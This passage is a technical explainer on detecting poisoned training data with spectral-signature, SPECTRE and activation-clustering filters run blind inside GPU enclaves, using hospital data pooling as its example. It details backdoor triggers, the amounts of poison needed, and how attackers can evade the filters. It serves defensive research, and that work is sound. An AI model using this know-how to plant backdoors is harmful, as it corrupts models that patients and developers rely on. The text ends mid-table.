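# Running spectral-signature and activation-clustering poison filters inside GPU enclaves

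## Hidden training data, poisoned examples and GPU enclaves

A poison filter searches a machine-learning training set for deliberately corrupted examples so that developers can remove them before training the final model. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are two such filters for neural networks, both from 2018. They examine the values that a network computes internally after training on the suspect data, because corruption is often easier to see there than in the data themselves. Developers normally run these filters on data that anyone on the team can open. Filtering is harder when several parties pool data that none of them may see. The filter then has to run inside a GPU enclave, a machine whose hardware prevents even its operator from reading what it processes.

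Suppose a dozen hospitals want to train one model to read chest scans, but none may show its patients' scans to the others or to the cloud company that rents out the computers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a solution for the similar case of health records: each hospital sends its raw records over an encrypted channel to a trusted computing environment, which trains on the pooled records and releases only the finished model. In federated learning, the better-known alternative, the data stay at each hospital and the hospitals share only model updates. The survey lists complexity, extra computation and a weaker model among the drawbacks of federated learning, but large projects have still used it. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) describes a brain-tumour collaboration around the University of Pennsylvania that used more than 3.7 million images from over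 6,000 patients at 71 sites. The scans never left their hospitals, and enclaves protected the model updates and the step that combined them.

Pooling scans inside an enclave keeps them secret, so if someone at one hospital slips in doctored scans, nobody at the other hospitals can open the files to check. Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, call this conflict between confidentiality and accountability a paradox, since only a dataset's owner can view it. Their system, CalTrain, was an early attempt to train on pooled private data with the help of an enclave.

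Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, make a related complaint that privacy law can restrict the comparisons across patients and institutions that would reveal an attack. In their hypothetical case, a radiology model misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups because an insider added about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million. Their estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is also hypothetical. The figure of 250 is better supported, since they conclude from 41 security studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough whatever the size of the dataset. If that holds, a bigger dataset makes the poison rarer, and so harder to find, without making it weaker.

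### Poison, triggers and backdoors

Poisoning means putting corrupted examples into training data to change what the trained model does. Crude poisoning lowers the model's accuracy, which an ordinary test will reveal. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that is harder to notice because it appears only when an input carries a mark the attacker chose, called the trigger.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a single-pixel backdoor in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. The attacker takes pictures of planes, turns one pixel near the bottom right grey, and labels the pictures "bird". These pictures are the poisoned examples. The grey pixel is the trigger, and "bird" is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. A network trained on the poisoned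 collection still classifies ordinary planes as planes, but it classifies planes with the grey pixel as birds.

Tran and his co-authors planted backdoors with as few as 250 poisoned images, about 5% of the target class (this share is the poison fraction, ε). Their models scored 92–93% on the normal test images, the same as a model trained on clean data, and sent around 90% of the triggered images to the target class. Accuracy tests would not have revealed the backdoor, because the normal test images do not contain the trigger. The attacker needed control over only some of the training data, which every hospital in a pool has, and did not need to touch the training program or the finished model.

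A person looking through the bird folder would have a fair chance of catching this attack. They could mistake the pixel for a bit of cloud but still notice that the folder contained 250 images of planes.

### Why the poison shows in activations

A neural network passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The vector of numbers that a hidden layer produces for an input is called that input's activations, or its representation. In the face-recognition network that Gu and colleagues used to test CalTrain, the layer just before the output produced 2,622 numbers for each picture. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, while later layers carry more information relevant to the label.

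In the raw pixels, one grey dot is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between photographs. Tran and colleagues tried their filter directly on the images and it failed, even after they had switched off the random flips and shifts that developers usually apply in training, which would have moved the dot around. Because the dot is an excellent predictor of the label "bird", the network learns to amplify it during training, and by the later layers it can dominate the vector.

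Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, give a slightly different explanation, which is that a real bird and a poisoned plane receive the same label for different reasons. The network labels the real bird from its bird features, but it labels the plane a bird because it detects plane features together with the trigger. When they plotted the last hidden layer of their poisoned networks, the activations in each attacked class formed two distinct clusters, while those of a class without poison did not. Similarly, in the CalTrain experiment with faces, the poisoned training photographs lay apart from the genuine ones under the same name and overlapped the test photographs that carried the trigger.

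Some backdoors may not separate this clearly, depending on the attack and how heavily the network relies on the trigger. The approach also requires training a preliminary model on the unfiltered data, including any poisoned examples, just to inspect its activations.

Both filters analyze the model's activations one class at a time. The spectral-signature filter finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most, scores each example by its distance from the class average along that direction, and removes the examples with the highest scores. The activation-clustering filter compresses the activations to fewer dimensions and splits them into two groups. If one group is suspiciously small, or the two are well separated, the filter treats the smaller group as poison. Neither method strictly needs a small set of examples known to be free of poison, which is an advantage when nobody is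 allowed to inspect the data to vet such a set.

### Filtering blind

When the training data is visible, flagging a suspicious group is only the first step. Chen and colleagues expect the user to check the group by eye, and suggest shrinking its images into a mosaic or averaging them into one picture. In their test on traffic signs, the mosaic of a group labelled "speed limit" was full of stop signs with a sticky note on them, so the poisoning was easy to see.

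In blind filtering, no person may look at the examples, flagged or not. This rules out the mosaic, so the decision to remove an example depends on the threshold alone. Setting that threshold is difficult because data that nobody has poisoned can also contain many errors. Gu and colleagues manually checked the 1,000 entries under one actor's name in VGG-Face, a public collection of face photographs. Nobody had attacked that class, yet only 49.7% of the entries were correct pictures of him. Another 24.3% were apparently mislabelled, and the remaining 26.0% had dead links. A filter that removes mislabelled scans along with the poison may do no harm, but scans of a rare disease can also look unlike the rest of their class, and in a blind run no radiologist can restore them.

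A filter's recall is the share of poisoned examples it removes, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean examples it removes. Nobody can measure either rate directly on the hospitals' real scans, because that would require knowing which scans are poisoned.

### What a GPU enclave is made of

Encryption protects data on disks and networks, but a processor needs unencrypted data to compute, and whoever controls the machine can read it. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, uses hardware isolation to prevent this. CalTrain had to rely on Intel processors whose enclaves protected only 128 MB of memory and included no GPU, so most of the neural network ran outside the enclave. NVIDIA's H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first GPU to support confidential computing. The later Blackwell and Rubin generations also support it, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI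 Solutions*.

A GPU enclave depends on a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts against the host using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The host's operating system and administrators can start and stop the VM, but they see only ciphertext. The VM holds the scans before they reach the GPU and fully controls the GPU's configuration. A break-in to the VM undermines the GPU's protection too, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent security study of the H100.

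Next the host switches the GPU into confidential-computing (CC) mode and resets it. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, the GPU's firmware wipes its memory, turns on a hardware firewall, and only then opens the PCIe connection to the CPU. Gu and colleagues tested that firewall as a hostile host would, by reading the whole 16 MB window of control registers. In CC mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented their purpose.

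The driver inside the confidential VM and the firmware on the GPU then agree on secret keys for encrypting the data they exchange, because the GPU is not allowed to access the VM's private memory. Software in the VM encrypts each batch of scans and places it in a bounce buffer, a stretch of shared memory that the host can see. The GPU fetches the batch from there and decrypts it. Results return the same way. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, identify the cipher as 256-bit AES-GCM, which also attaches a tag to every message so that the receiver can detect tampering. Both ends keep a running count of messages, so an old message sent again fails the check. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, attribute most of the slowdown in CC mode to this transfer through the bounce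 buffer.

Past that point, data are unencrypted inside the CPU and GPU packages. The GPU package includes the high-bandwidth memory mounted beside the processor, so while a filter runs on an H100, the scans, the preliminary model and the activations sit unencrypted in the card's 80 GB of memory. The firewall stops the host from reading this memory, and reading it physically would mean opening the chip package. NVIDIA's guarantees don't cover sophisticated physical attacks of that kind.

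Sources disagree about whether the newer Blackwell cards encrypt their high-bandwidth memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100 does, but its authors could not test one. Verma and Drean, who ran benchmarks on B300s, list that memory as unencrypted, and a planner should assume that they are right. The RTX PRO 6000 is a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the package, and NVIDIA's release notes confirm that it does encrypt the traffic to them. Jobs that need several GPUs also send data over NVLink, the connection between the cards. The eight-GPU Hopper configuration leaves this traffic unencrypted, whereas Blackwell encrypts it.

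Gu and colleagues found that a hostile host could read some of the bookkeeping around commands to the GPU, and could perhaps infer the size of certain transfers from their timing. They could not assess the path through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, because much of it is closed source. Training programs send their data by that path, and users have little evidence that it is secure beyond NVIDIA's own assurances.

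The hospital first needs to know that the remote machine is such an enclave. It can check this through attestation, which provides a signed hardware report of what hardware and software is running. NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU at manufacture. The GPU's report contains cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and its signature traces back to that key. The CPU issues a corresponding report on the confidential VM. A verifier compares both reports with known good values, and the hospital releases the key that decrypts its scans only if they match. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes this order, with verification before any secret enters the VM.

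### Who trusts whom with what

Gu and colleagues built CalTrain on the assumption that a contributor may be malicious. They also allowed for contributors who do similar damage without meaning to, either because they label data carelessly or because an intruder has taken over their computers. Contributors do not trust one another with their scans.

The operator may run the computation honestly while trying to learn what is in it, a mild adversary that *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes. The hardware is designed to protect against stronger attacks too, including a host that tampers with traffic to the GPU or flashes new firmware onto it. It does not stop an operator from shutting the machine down. Everyone has to trust the chip makers. The contributors must also agree beforehand on the program that will handle their data, because the enclave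 offers little secrecy if that program leaks the data.

An enclave keeps the data secret and the code unaltered, but it doesn't ensure that the data are good. CalTrain, for example, authenticates every batch and discards anything from an unregistered sender, yet poison from a registered hospital passes because the check verifies who sent a scan, not whether its label is true. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024), which presents an enclave training system named Citadel++, also treats poisoning as a separate concern from secrecy and suggests checking the datasets inside the enclave. A poison filter is one such check, but running it in an enclave doesn't make it better at detecting poison, and a badly chosen threshold will still be applied exactly as written.

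### The order of the job

Because the hospitals release their keys only after attestation, the people in charge have to settle almost everything before the first real scan arrives. They first choose a filter that suits the kind of poison they fear. Then they decide on the preliminary model's architecture, how long to train it and which layer's activations to keep. They can rehearse all of this on public scans.

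There appears to be no published end-to-end measurement of either filter in a GPU enclave. Any estimate of the memory and time they need therefore has to combine results from the detector papers, benchmarks of enclaves running other workloads, and calculation, and it should keep measured figures separate from calculated ones.

The parties must then fix the thresholds before attestation, because each contributor is agreeing to a particular program with particular settings. Citadel++ enforces this by tying each dataset's key to the attested software and the agreed configuration of the training session. Once the attestation reports are verified, the hospitals release their keys. The enclave trains the preliminary model, runs the filter, trains the final model on the remaining scans, and releases only that model.

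## The spectral-signature filter

The spectral-signature filter looks for a poisoned minority within a class. It assumes that the poisoned examples lie together in the preliminary model's activations, far enough from the clean ones to change the direction in which the class varies most. Tran and colleagues took the idea from robust statistics, which studies how to get reliable estimates from partly corrupted data. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class, but must supply an upper limit on how many examples the attacker has poisoned.

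### The algorithm step by step

In the 2018 algorithm, ε is that upper limit, given as a number of examples, such as 250, rather than a share of the class.

1. Train the preliminary model on the whole training set, poison included.
2. Take one class. Run its n examples through the model and record the activations of a chosen hidden layer, a vector R(x) of d numbers for each example x.
3. Average the n vectors and subtract the average, R̄, from each. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix M with n rows and d columns.
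4. Find the top right singular vector of M. This is a direction v, of length 1, along which the centred activations spread out more than along any other. It is also the top eigenvector of the class's covariance matrix.
5. Give each example the score τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², the square of its distance from the average along v.
6. Delete the 1.5ε examples with the highest scores.
7. Do the same for every other class, put the survivors together, and train a new network on them from random starting weights.

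The poison can lie on either side of the average along v, and squaring treats both sides alike. The factor of 1.5 allows for clean examples that happen to score high. The final training run must start from scratch because the preliminary model has already learned the backdoor, so the filter requires a second full training run.

Because nobody knows the target class, step 7 deletes examples from every class, and most of them are clean. Suppose an attacker adds 250 poisoned images to one class of CIFAR-10 and the filter's limit is exactly right. The filter then deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes. Even if it catches all the poison, it also deletes 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the clean data. With 500 poisoned images, the loss doubles to 14%. CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, but classes in hospital data rarely are, and deleting 375 examples from each would remove every scan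 of a rare disease that has only 300. Hospitals pooling their data would have to delete a share of each class instead of a fixed number.

In the published NIPS (2018) reviews of the paper, one referee asked how much computation step 4 takes. It takes little, because the filter uses only one singular vector, which a program can find by repeatedly multiplying a trial vector by M and its transpose. For 5,250 examples with 4,096 activations each, one round takes about 43 million multiplications. By calculation, a hundred rounds would take a modern GPU a fraction of a second. A full singular value decomposition (SVD) of a large matrix can cause problems. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) ran one on CIFAR-10 matrices of about 5,000 by 8,192 numbers. The default routine in the numerical library NumPy kept stopping with an out-of-memory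 error, although the machine had plenty of free memory, and Tamang had to switch to another routine.

### Why the top direction points at the poison

Tran and colleagues support the method with a lemma about a mixture of clean and poisoned points. From here on, ε is the fraction of points that are poisoned, and it is below one half. Neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If the squared distance between the groups' means is at least 6σ²/ε, then some threshold on the distance from the overall mean along v separates the groups, with less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side.

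Mixing two groups whose means are a distance Δ apart adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line joining the means. With 5% poison and the smallest distance the lemma allows, this adds 5.7σ². The spread inside the groups contributes at most σ² in any direction, so a direction at right angles to the line has a variance of at most σ², far too little to be the top direction, v. With 5% poison, these bounds put v within 25 degrees of the line.

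Poisoned examples score high and clean examples score low because the overall average lies close to the mean of the larger, clean group. At 5% poison, the average is one-twentieth of the way from the clean mean to the poisoned mean. The poisoned mean is therefore 19 times as far from the average as the clean mean is, and its squared distance is 361 times as large.

At 5% poison, the distance between the means along v is still at least 9.9σ. The last step of the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, to show that at least 95% of each group lies within 4.5σ of its own mean. This leaves just enough space for a threshold between the two ranges.

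The argument fails when half the class is poison, because the average then lies midway between the clean and poisoned images and both get similar scores. This happened when Tamang poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and gave every poisoned image the same label, which made that class half poison. The backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images, but the filter scored a random poisoned image above a random clean one only 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tamang lists the failure as unexplained, but the position of the average is a likely reason.

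Rare poison is the more realistic difficulty. The table gives the distance between the means that the lemma requires, calculated from the formula.

| Poison fraction (ε) | Poisoned examples in a class of 5,000 | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 250 | 11σ |
| 1% | 50 | 24.5σ |
| 0.1% | 5 | 77σ |

If there are a hundredth as many poisoned examples, they have to lie ten times as far away, because each one adds a small amount to the variance along the line. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical radiology case with 250 poisoned images among a million. If the target class holds half of those million images, the required distance is about 110σ.

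Even when the condition holds, the lemma doesn't guarantee that the filter removes all the poison. In a class of 5,000 with 250 poisoned examples, up to 237 clean ones may score above the threshold, and in the worst case they outrank all the poison. The filter deletes 375 examples, so the lemma guarantees the removal of only about 138 poisoned ones, or 55%. The lemma also describes ideal distributions, while a filter works from a finite sample. The finite-sample version raises the constant from 6 to 10 and requires the number of examples to grow with d/ε times a logarithm. For 4,096 activations and 5% poison, d/ε alone is about 82,000, and a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images. The paper doesn't specify the constant in this sample-size requirement, so we can't calculate exactly how far short the experiments fell.

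The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the filter often works well below the required distance. Tran and colleagues published enough figures to check this for two of their attacks. Adding poisoned planes moved the average of the "bird" class by 6.19 units, and the clean birds' top singular value of 1,194 corresponds to a σ of 16.9. If they added 500 planes, as in their plots, the clean and poisoned means lay 68 units apart, or about 4σ. The same calculation for cars labelled as cats gives 5.6σ. Both are upper limits, because the poisoned images may have had a wider spread than the clean ones. The lemma requires 8.1σ at that poison fraction, yet in every run they reported with this network and 500 poisoned images, the filter missed at most seven. Chebyshev's inequality has to hold for even the worst-case distribution, and real activations are evidently easier to separate.

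But the mathematics applies to any distinctive minority group, poisoned or not. If one hospital supplies 5% of a class and its scanner gives the images a distinctive look, its clean scans would also form such a group. The filter would delete them first, and nobody would see this happen in a blind run.

The lemma also compares averages, so the poisoned examples have to move in roughly the same direction. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) warns that triggers that vary between examples can avoid leaving a strong signature, and that an attacker who knows about the filter can craft poison to mimic clean activations.

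### The CIFAR-10 experiments of 2018

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a common type of image network. They chose four pairs of source and target classes by hand and four at random. For most attacks, they also chose the trigger's shape (a single pixel, an X or an L), position and colour at random. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class, trained the network, ran one round of filtering and retrained. Then they measured how often the retrained network assigned 1,000 test images containing the trigger to the target class.

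In 20 of the 36 runs on this network, the filter removed every poisoned image. With 500 poisoned images, it missed at most seven. With 250, its worst result was on planes labelled as birds, where it missed 57 poisoned images, for a recall of 77%. Retraining after this filtering still cut the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. For comparison, a network trained without poison misclassified 1.2% of the same images as birds. Accuracy on normal test images barely changed.

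The filter did worst in the run where the network had learned the backdoor least well. In twelve of the eighteen runs with 250 poisoned images, the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time, and the filter left at most one poisoned image per run. In the other six, it left 57, 24, 14, 10, 7 and 1. This fits the explanation that training amplifies the trigger's signal. It also means that a weakly learned backdoor is harder to find, so training the preliminary model too briefly could leave poisoned images in the data.

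A blind run has less information than the experimenters had. They knew how many images they had poisoned and which ones. This let them compare layers, which a blind run cannot do, and they read the activations from the second-to-last residual unit because the filter removed the most poison there on average. But the filter also worked on many of the other late layers. In a repeat with a VGG network, an older design, 250 poisoned images often failed to plant a backdoor. With 500, the filter left between 0 and 23 poisoned images.

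The NIPS referees asked a harder question, whether the filter could mistake a natural subgroup of a class for poison, such as the bears, dogs or cats in a class called "mammals". The published paper includes a test that merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets". Some runs poisoned "pets" with triggered cars, and others poisoned the car class with triggered pets. The filter removed every poisoned car from "pets" at both poison levels. It left at most six poisoned pets among the cars, and no attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time after retraining.

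The result is reassuring about mixed classes, but "pets" was an easy case because cats and dogs were equally common, so the average lay about midway between them and neither group stood out as a minority. The experiment did not include a small, distinct group of clean examples, such as those from the hospital with the odd scanner. After the authors replied to the reviews, one referee still objected that they had not tested harmless outliers, strongly separated groups, or an attacker who tries to get around the filter.

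### SPECTRE: whiten first, then score

Clean activations often vary much more in some directions than in others, so the top direction may have nothing to do with the poison. Suppose the clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and that 5% of the class is poison, displaced by 12 along the second axis. The total variance is 100 along the first axis and 7.8 along the second, so the filter picks the first axis, where poisoned and clean examples look the same.

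One remedy is to score examples along several singular vectors instead of one. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, using models that summarise computer programs. With 1% poison, the attack still succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the filter used three vectors or fewer, and 10.8% when it used ten or more. At 5% and 10% poison, fewer vectors worked slightly better. This may be because rare poison adds too little variance to show up in the first few vectors. In a blind run, however, nobody knows the poison fraction, which they would need to choose the number of vectors.

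Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, addressed the cause of the problem by whitening the activations before scoring them. Whitening rescales the data so that the clean examples have the same variance in every direction. In the example above, it shrinks the first axis tenfold and leaves the second alone, so the variances become 1 and 7.8 and the top direction points at the poison. In terms of the lemma, σ falls from 10 to 1 and the required distance falls from 110 to 11, which is less than the displacement of 12.

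The scaling has to come from the clean examples alone. The poison inflates the variance along the second axis, so whitening with the covariance of the whole class would shrink that axis too, and the signal would disappear. Because nobody knows which examples are clean, SPECTRE uses a robust estimator that assumes the clean activations are roughly Gaussian. The estimator computes a covariance, searches for a combination of the data that varies more than a Gaussian would allow, sets aside the points responsible, and repeats until it finds no more. Setting points aside affects only the estimate, and SPECTRE later uses the scores to choose which examples to delete.

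The complete procedure projects a class's activations onto their top k singular vectors, robustly estimates the clean mean and covariance, whitens all the examples, scores them, and removes those with the highest scores, up to 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples. The score, which is also new, blends an example's squared length after whitening with its squared projection on the top direction, because each alone failed on some attacks.

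Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with the original filter on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet and training settings modelled on the 2018 experiments. They labelled poisoned trucks as deer. Some attacks used one coloured pixel as the trigger. Others split the poisoned images into two groups, each with a different pixel, which spreads the signature over more directions. These attacks showed both pixels together at test time. A third kind overlaid a faint wave pattern on the image. The researchers gave both filters the true number of poisoned images.

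| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, no filter | Original filter: removed | Original filter: success after retraining | SPECTRE: removed | SPECTRE: success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 172 | 91.4% | 495 | 0.0% |
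| Wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 97.6% | 493 | 0.4% |

With 125 poisoned images, the original filter deleted only clean images of deer and made the attack succeed more often. With 250, it removed 103 of the poisoned images, far fewer than the 193 removed in the worst run that Tran and colleagues reported.

The original filter's performance depends heavily on the source and target classes. Across ten pairs of classes, each with 500 poisoned images with a single-pixel trigger, it removed between 195 and 491 of those images. It brought the attack's success rate below 5% in only four pairs. Several of the backdoors it missed were strong, so a well-learned backdoor is not always as easy to find as the 2018 results suggest. SPECTRE removed at least 493 poisoned images in every pair and left the attack's success rate at 7.2% or lower.

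The robust estimate accounts for much of the gain. On the single-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images, a version without whitening removed 131, one that whitened with the ordinary covariance removed 203, and full SPECTRE removed 249. With 125 poisoned images, they removed 0, 51 and 124.

According to the paper's abstract, SPECTRE completely removes the backdoor whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, but the appendix contains exceptions. When the authors poisoned the "truck" class with 500 plane images carrying three different pixels, SPECTRE removed 374 of them, and the attack still worked 57.6% of the time when all three pixels were shown together. When they used the same kind of trigger on 125 dog images labelled as cats, it removed one. The authors suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poisoned examples in an earlier layer than the one they inspected.

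SPECTRE can find the target class by itself, which would help a blind run because a filter that knows the target class need not delete clean examples from all the others. It computes the average score for each class and each value of k, and takes the highest. This picked the right class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. Across the attacks, a fixed k of 20 removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case, while SPECTRE's automatic choice of k removed 98.2% on average and never less than 87.1%. SPECTRE must still be given an upper limit on the amount of poison.

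The theory came later than the experiments and covers less. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) proved for the first time, in a simplified setting, that a defence based on robust covariance can stop a network from learning a backdoor. They also found that long training weakens this protection. With 3% of participants malicious, SPECTRE resisted the attack longest of the existing defences they tested, but the small amount of poison it missed in each round accumulated, and over 12,000 rounds the attack's success rate approached 100%. Hospitals that keep training the same model on new scans would face a similar risk.

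SPECTRE needs more computation than the original filter. The direct method for the robust estimate stores a matrix of k⁴ numbers. At eight bytes per number, this takes 800 MB for k = 100 but would take more than two petabytes for all 4,096 activations, so the projection onto k dimensions is essential. Hayase and colleagues avoid storing the matrix, which by calculation cuts the working data for a class of 5,250 examples to about 4 MB. Trying every k up to 100 in each of ten classes takes a thousand runs of the filter. For all the experiments in the paper, the filters took about 200 CPU-core hours in total, and training took about 100 GPU hours on NVIDIA 2080 Ti cards. Because the filters ran on CPUs, an enclave could run them inside the confidential VM, and the activations would cross the bounce buffer only once.

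## The activation-clustering filter

The activation-clustering filter relies on the same separation between clean and poisoned activations, but divides each class into two groups instead of ranking its members. In Chen and colleagues' 2018 tests, the two groups matched the clean and poisoned examples almost perfectly. Deciding whether a class contained any poison was harder, because the method produces two groups even when a class is clean.

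### From activations to two clusters

1. Train the preliminary model on the whole training set, poison included.
2. Run every training example through the model and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by class.
4. Within each class, reduce the activations to about 10 numbers per example with independent component analysis (ICA).
5. Split the class into two clusters with an algorithm called k-means.
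6. Apply a verdict rule to decide whether one of the clusters is poison.

In step 3, the paper's text sorts the examples by label, but its pseudocode sorts them by the class the model predicts. The two usually agree on training data, but they differ for poison the model has not learned. If the model still classifies a poisoned plane labeled as a bird as a plane, the pseudocode puts it among the real planes, where it looks ordinary. Sorting by label keeps it among the birds, which is safer for a blind run.

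Step 4 reduces the number of dimensions because k-means depends on distances, which become less informative as dimensions are added. Chen and his co-authors got roughly equal results with 6, 10 and 14 components. They also found ICA more effective than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. FastICA, the usual program for ICA, whitens the data along those same directions and then rotates the result. Rotation doesn't change distances, so only the whitening can make k-means results differ between ICA and PCA.

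K-means starts with two provisional centres and assigns each example to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, explains why this tends to produce clusters of similar size. With two clusters, the algorithm is in effect looking for the split that maximises

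N₁ × N₂ × D²,

where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the clusters and D is the distance between their centres. The product N₁ × N₂ is largest when the halves are equal, so a small cluster has to be far away to compensate.

If a class has 5,000 examples and its clean activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every direction, splitting the clean examples down the middle puts the two centres about 1.6σ apart. For k-means to split off the poison instead, the poison must lie at least 2.2σ from the clean average if it makes up 15% of the class, 3.7σ at 5%, and 8σ at 1%. As with the spectral lemma, the required distance grows tenfold when the poison becomes a hundred times rarer.

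Whitening with the covariance of the whole class would ruin the spectral-signature filter, but it can help activation clustering. In the earlier example, the clean activations spread widely along one axis, and the poison was displaced along the other. Without whitening, k-means would cut the wide axis in half, since that split scores nine times as high as the correct one. After whitening, the correct split scores about 37% higher than the cut through the middle. Whitening makes the variances along the two axes equal, but k-means can still use the gap between the groups. This works only if the poison's direction is among the ten that the reduction keeps.

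### How well the clusters matched the poison in 2018

Chen and colleagues expect a poisoned plane's activations to stay near those of ordinary planes, because a backdoored network must still distinguish planes from birds. Training never requires the network to distinguish one kind of bird from another, so clean birds should differ less from each other than from the poisoned planes. This argument assumes that the attacker takes examples from another class. If the attacker instead puts the trigger on real birds, the filter has no such resemblance to detect.

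"Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" mainly tested the filter on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Some images had a few pixels inverted in the bottom right corner and were labelled as the next digit up, with nines becoming zeros. The results are given as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged examples that are poison) with recall (the share of poison that is flagged). With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the network's activations scored 99.96%, while clustering the raw pixels scored 15.8%. At 33% poison, the raw pixels scored 86.4%, so using activations made more difference when the poison was rarer.

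The filter scored perfectly on the other two datasets. One was LISA, the set of American traffic signs with sticky notes on the mislabelled stop signs. The other was a set of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, in which the researchers added the word "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews and labelled them negative.

One experiment tested whether the filter would confuse a mixed class with a poisoned one. It merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a class called "7+" and poisoned it with fours, fives and sixes. K-means separated the poison from the legitimate digits, rather than the digits from one another, with an F1 score of 99.68%. In a plot of the activations, the poison lay close to the genuine fours, fives and sixes, while the sevens, eights and nines were much less distinct. The score was 100% for LISA's varied class of warning signs, which was poisoned with both stop signs and speed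 limit signs.

All of these experiments used a lot of poison, between 10% and 33% of a class. On LISA, the researchers could not plant a backdoor with 10% or less, whereas Tran's group had needed only 5% on CIFAR-10. Every digit in the MNIST test was a target, so there were no clean classes that the filter could wrongly flag.

### Deciding whether a cluster is poison

K-means splits a class into two clusters even when the class is clean. Chen and colleagues clustered ten classes from their three datasets, each with and without poison. In the clean versions, the smaller cluster held between 30% and 47% of the class. A filter that always deletes the smaller cluster would therefore remove about 40% of an average clean class.

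Some current software treats the smaller cluster as suspicious by default or by design. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, flags the smaller cluster in each class, although it uses the flagged examples to train another model instead of simply deleting them. The code that Chen's group released, described in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* documentation, has an option called "smaller" that also treats the smaller cluster as suspicious. Hospitals should not use that option without a further check.

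Chen and colleagues proposed three rules for making the decision automatically.

Exclusionary reclassification removes the suspicious cluster, trains a new model on the remaining data, and uses that model to classify the removed examples. If l of them receive their original label and p receive the most common other label, the score is l/p. The recommended threshold is 1. If the score is higher, the examples received their original label more often than any other, so the cluster is probably clean. If it is lower, they received one other label more often than their original, and the method treats them as poison from that other class.

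This rule doesn't require anyone to see an example, but it does require at least one additional training run. It can fail if the clustering leaves enough poison behind. The new model then learns the backdoor from the remaining poisoned examples and gives the removed ones their false label, which makes the cluster look clean. Poison made from correctly labelled images would also pass, because a clean model assigns those images the labels they already have. For the same reason, Chen's explanation of the gap does not apply to this kind of poison.

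The relative-size rule takes less computation. If the attacker could have poisoned at most p% of a class, the rule flags any cluster smaller than p% of that class. The workshop version by Chen and colleagues also flags a cluster of exactly p%. A few stray clean examples can push a poisoned cluster over the limit, so p needs some margin. Tamang used 35%, which is also the default in TrojanVision's *training_filtering*, a second public implementation.

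The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. An example's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other examples in its own cluster and b is its average distance to those in the other cluster. The rule averages these scores over the class and treats the smaller cluster as poison if the average is high. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for users who have no clean set to calibrate it. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) uses the same formula to measure how far clean and poisoned activations overlap.

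The published values for the ten classes are enough to work out how each rule would have performed. In this table, a class counts as poisoned only if its silhouette score exceeds the threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Poisoned classes caught, of 10 | Clean classes flagged, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
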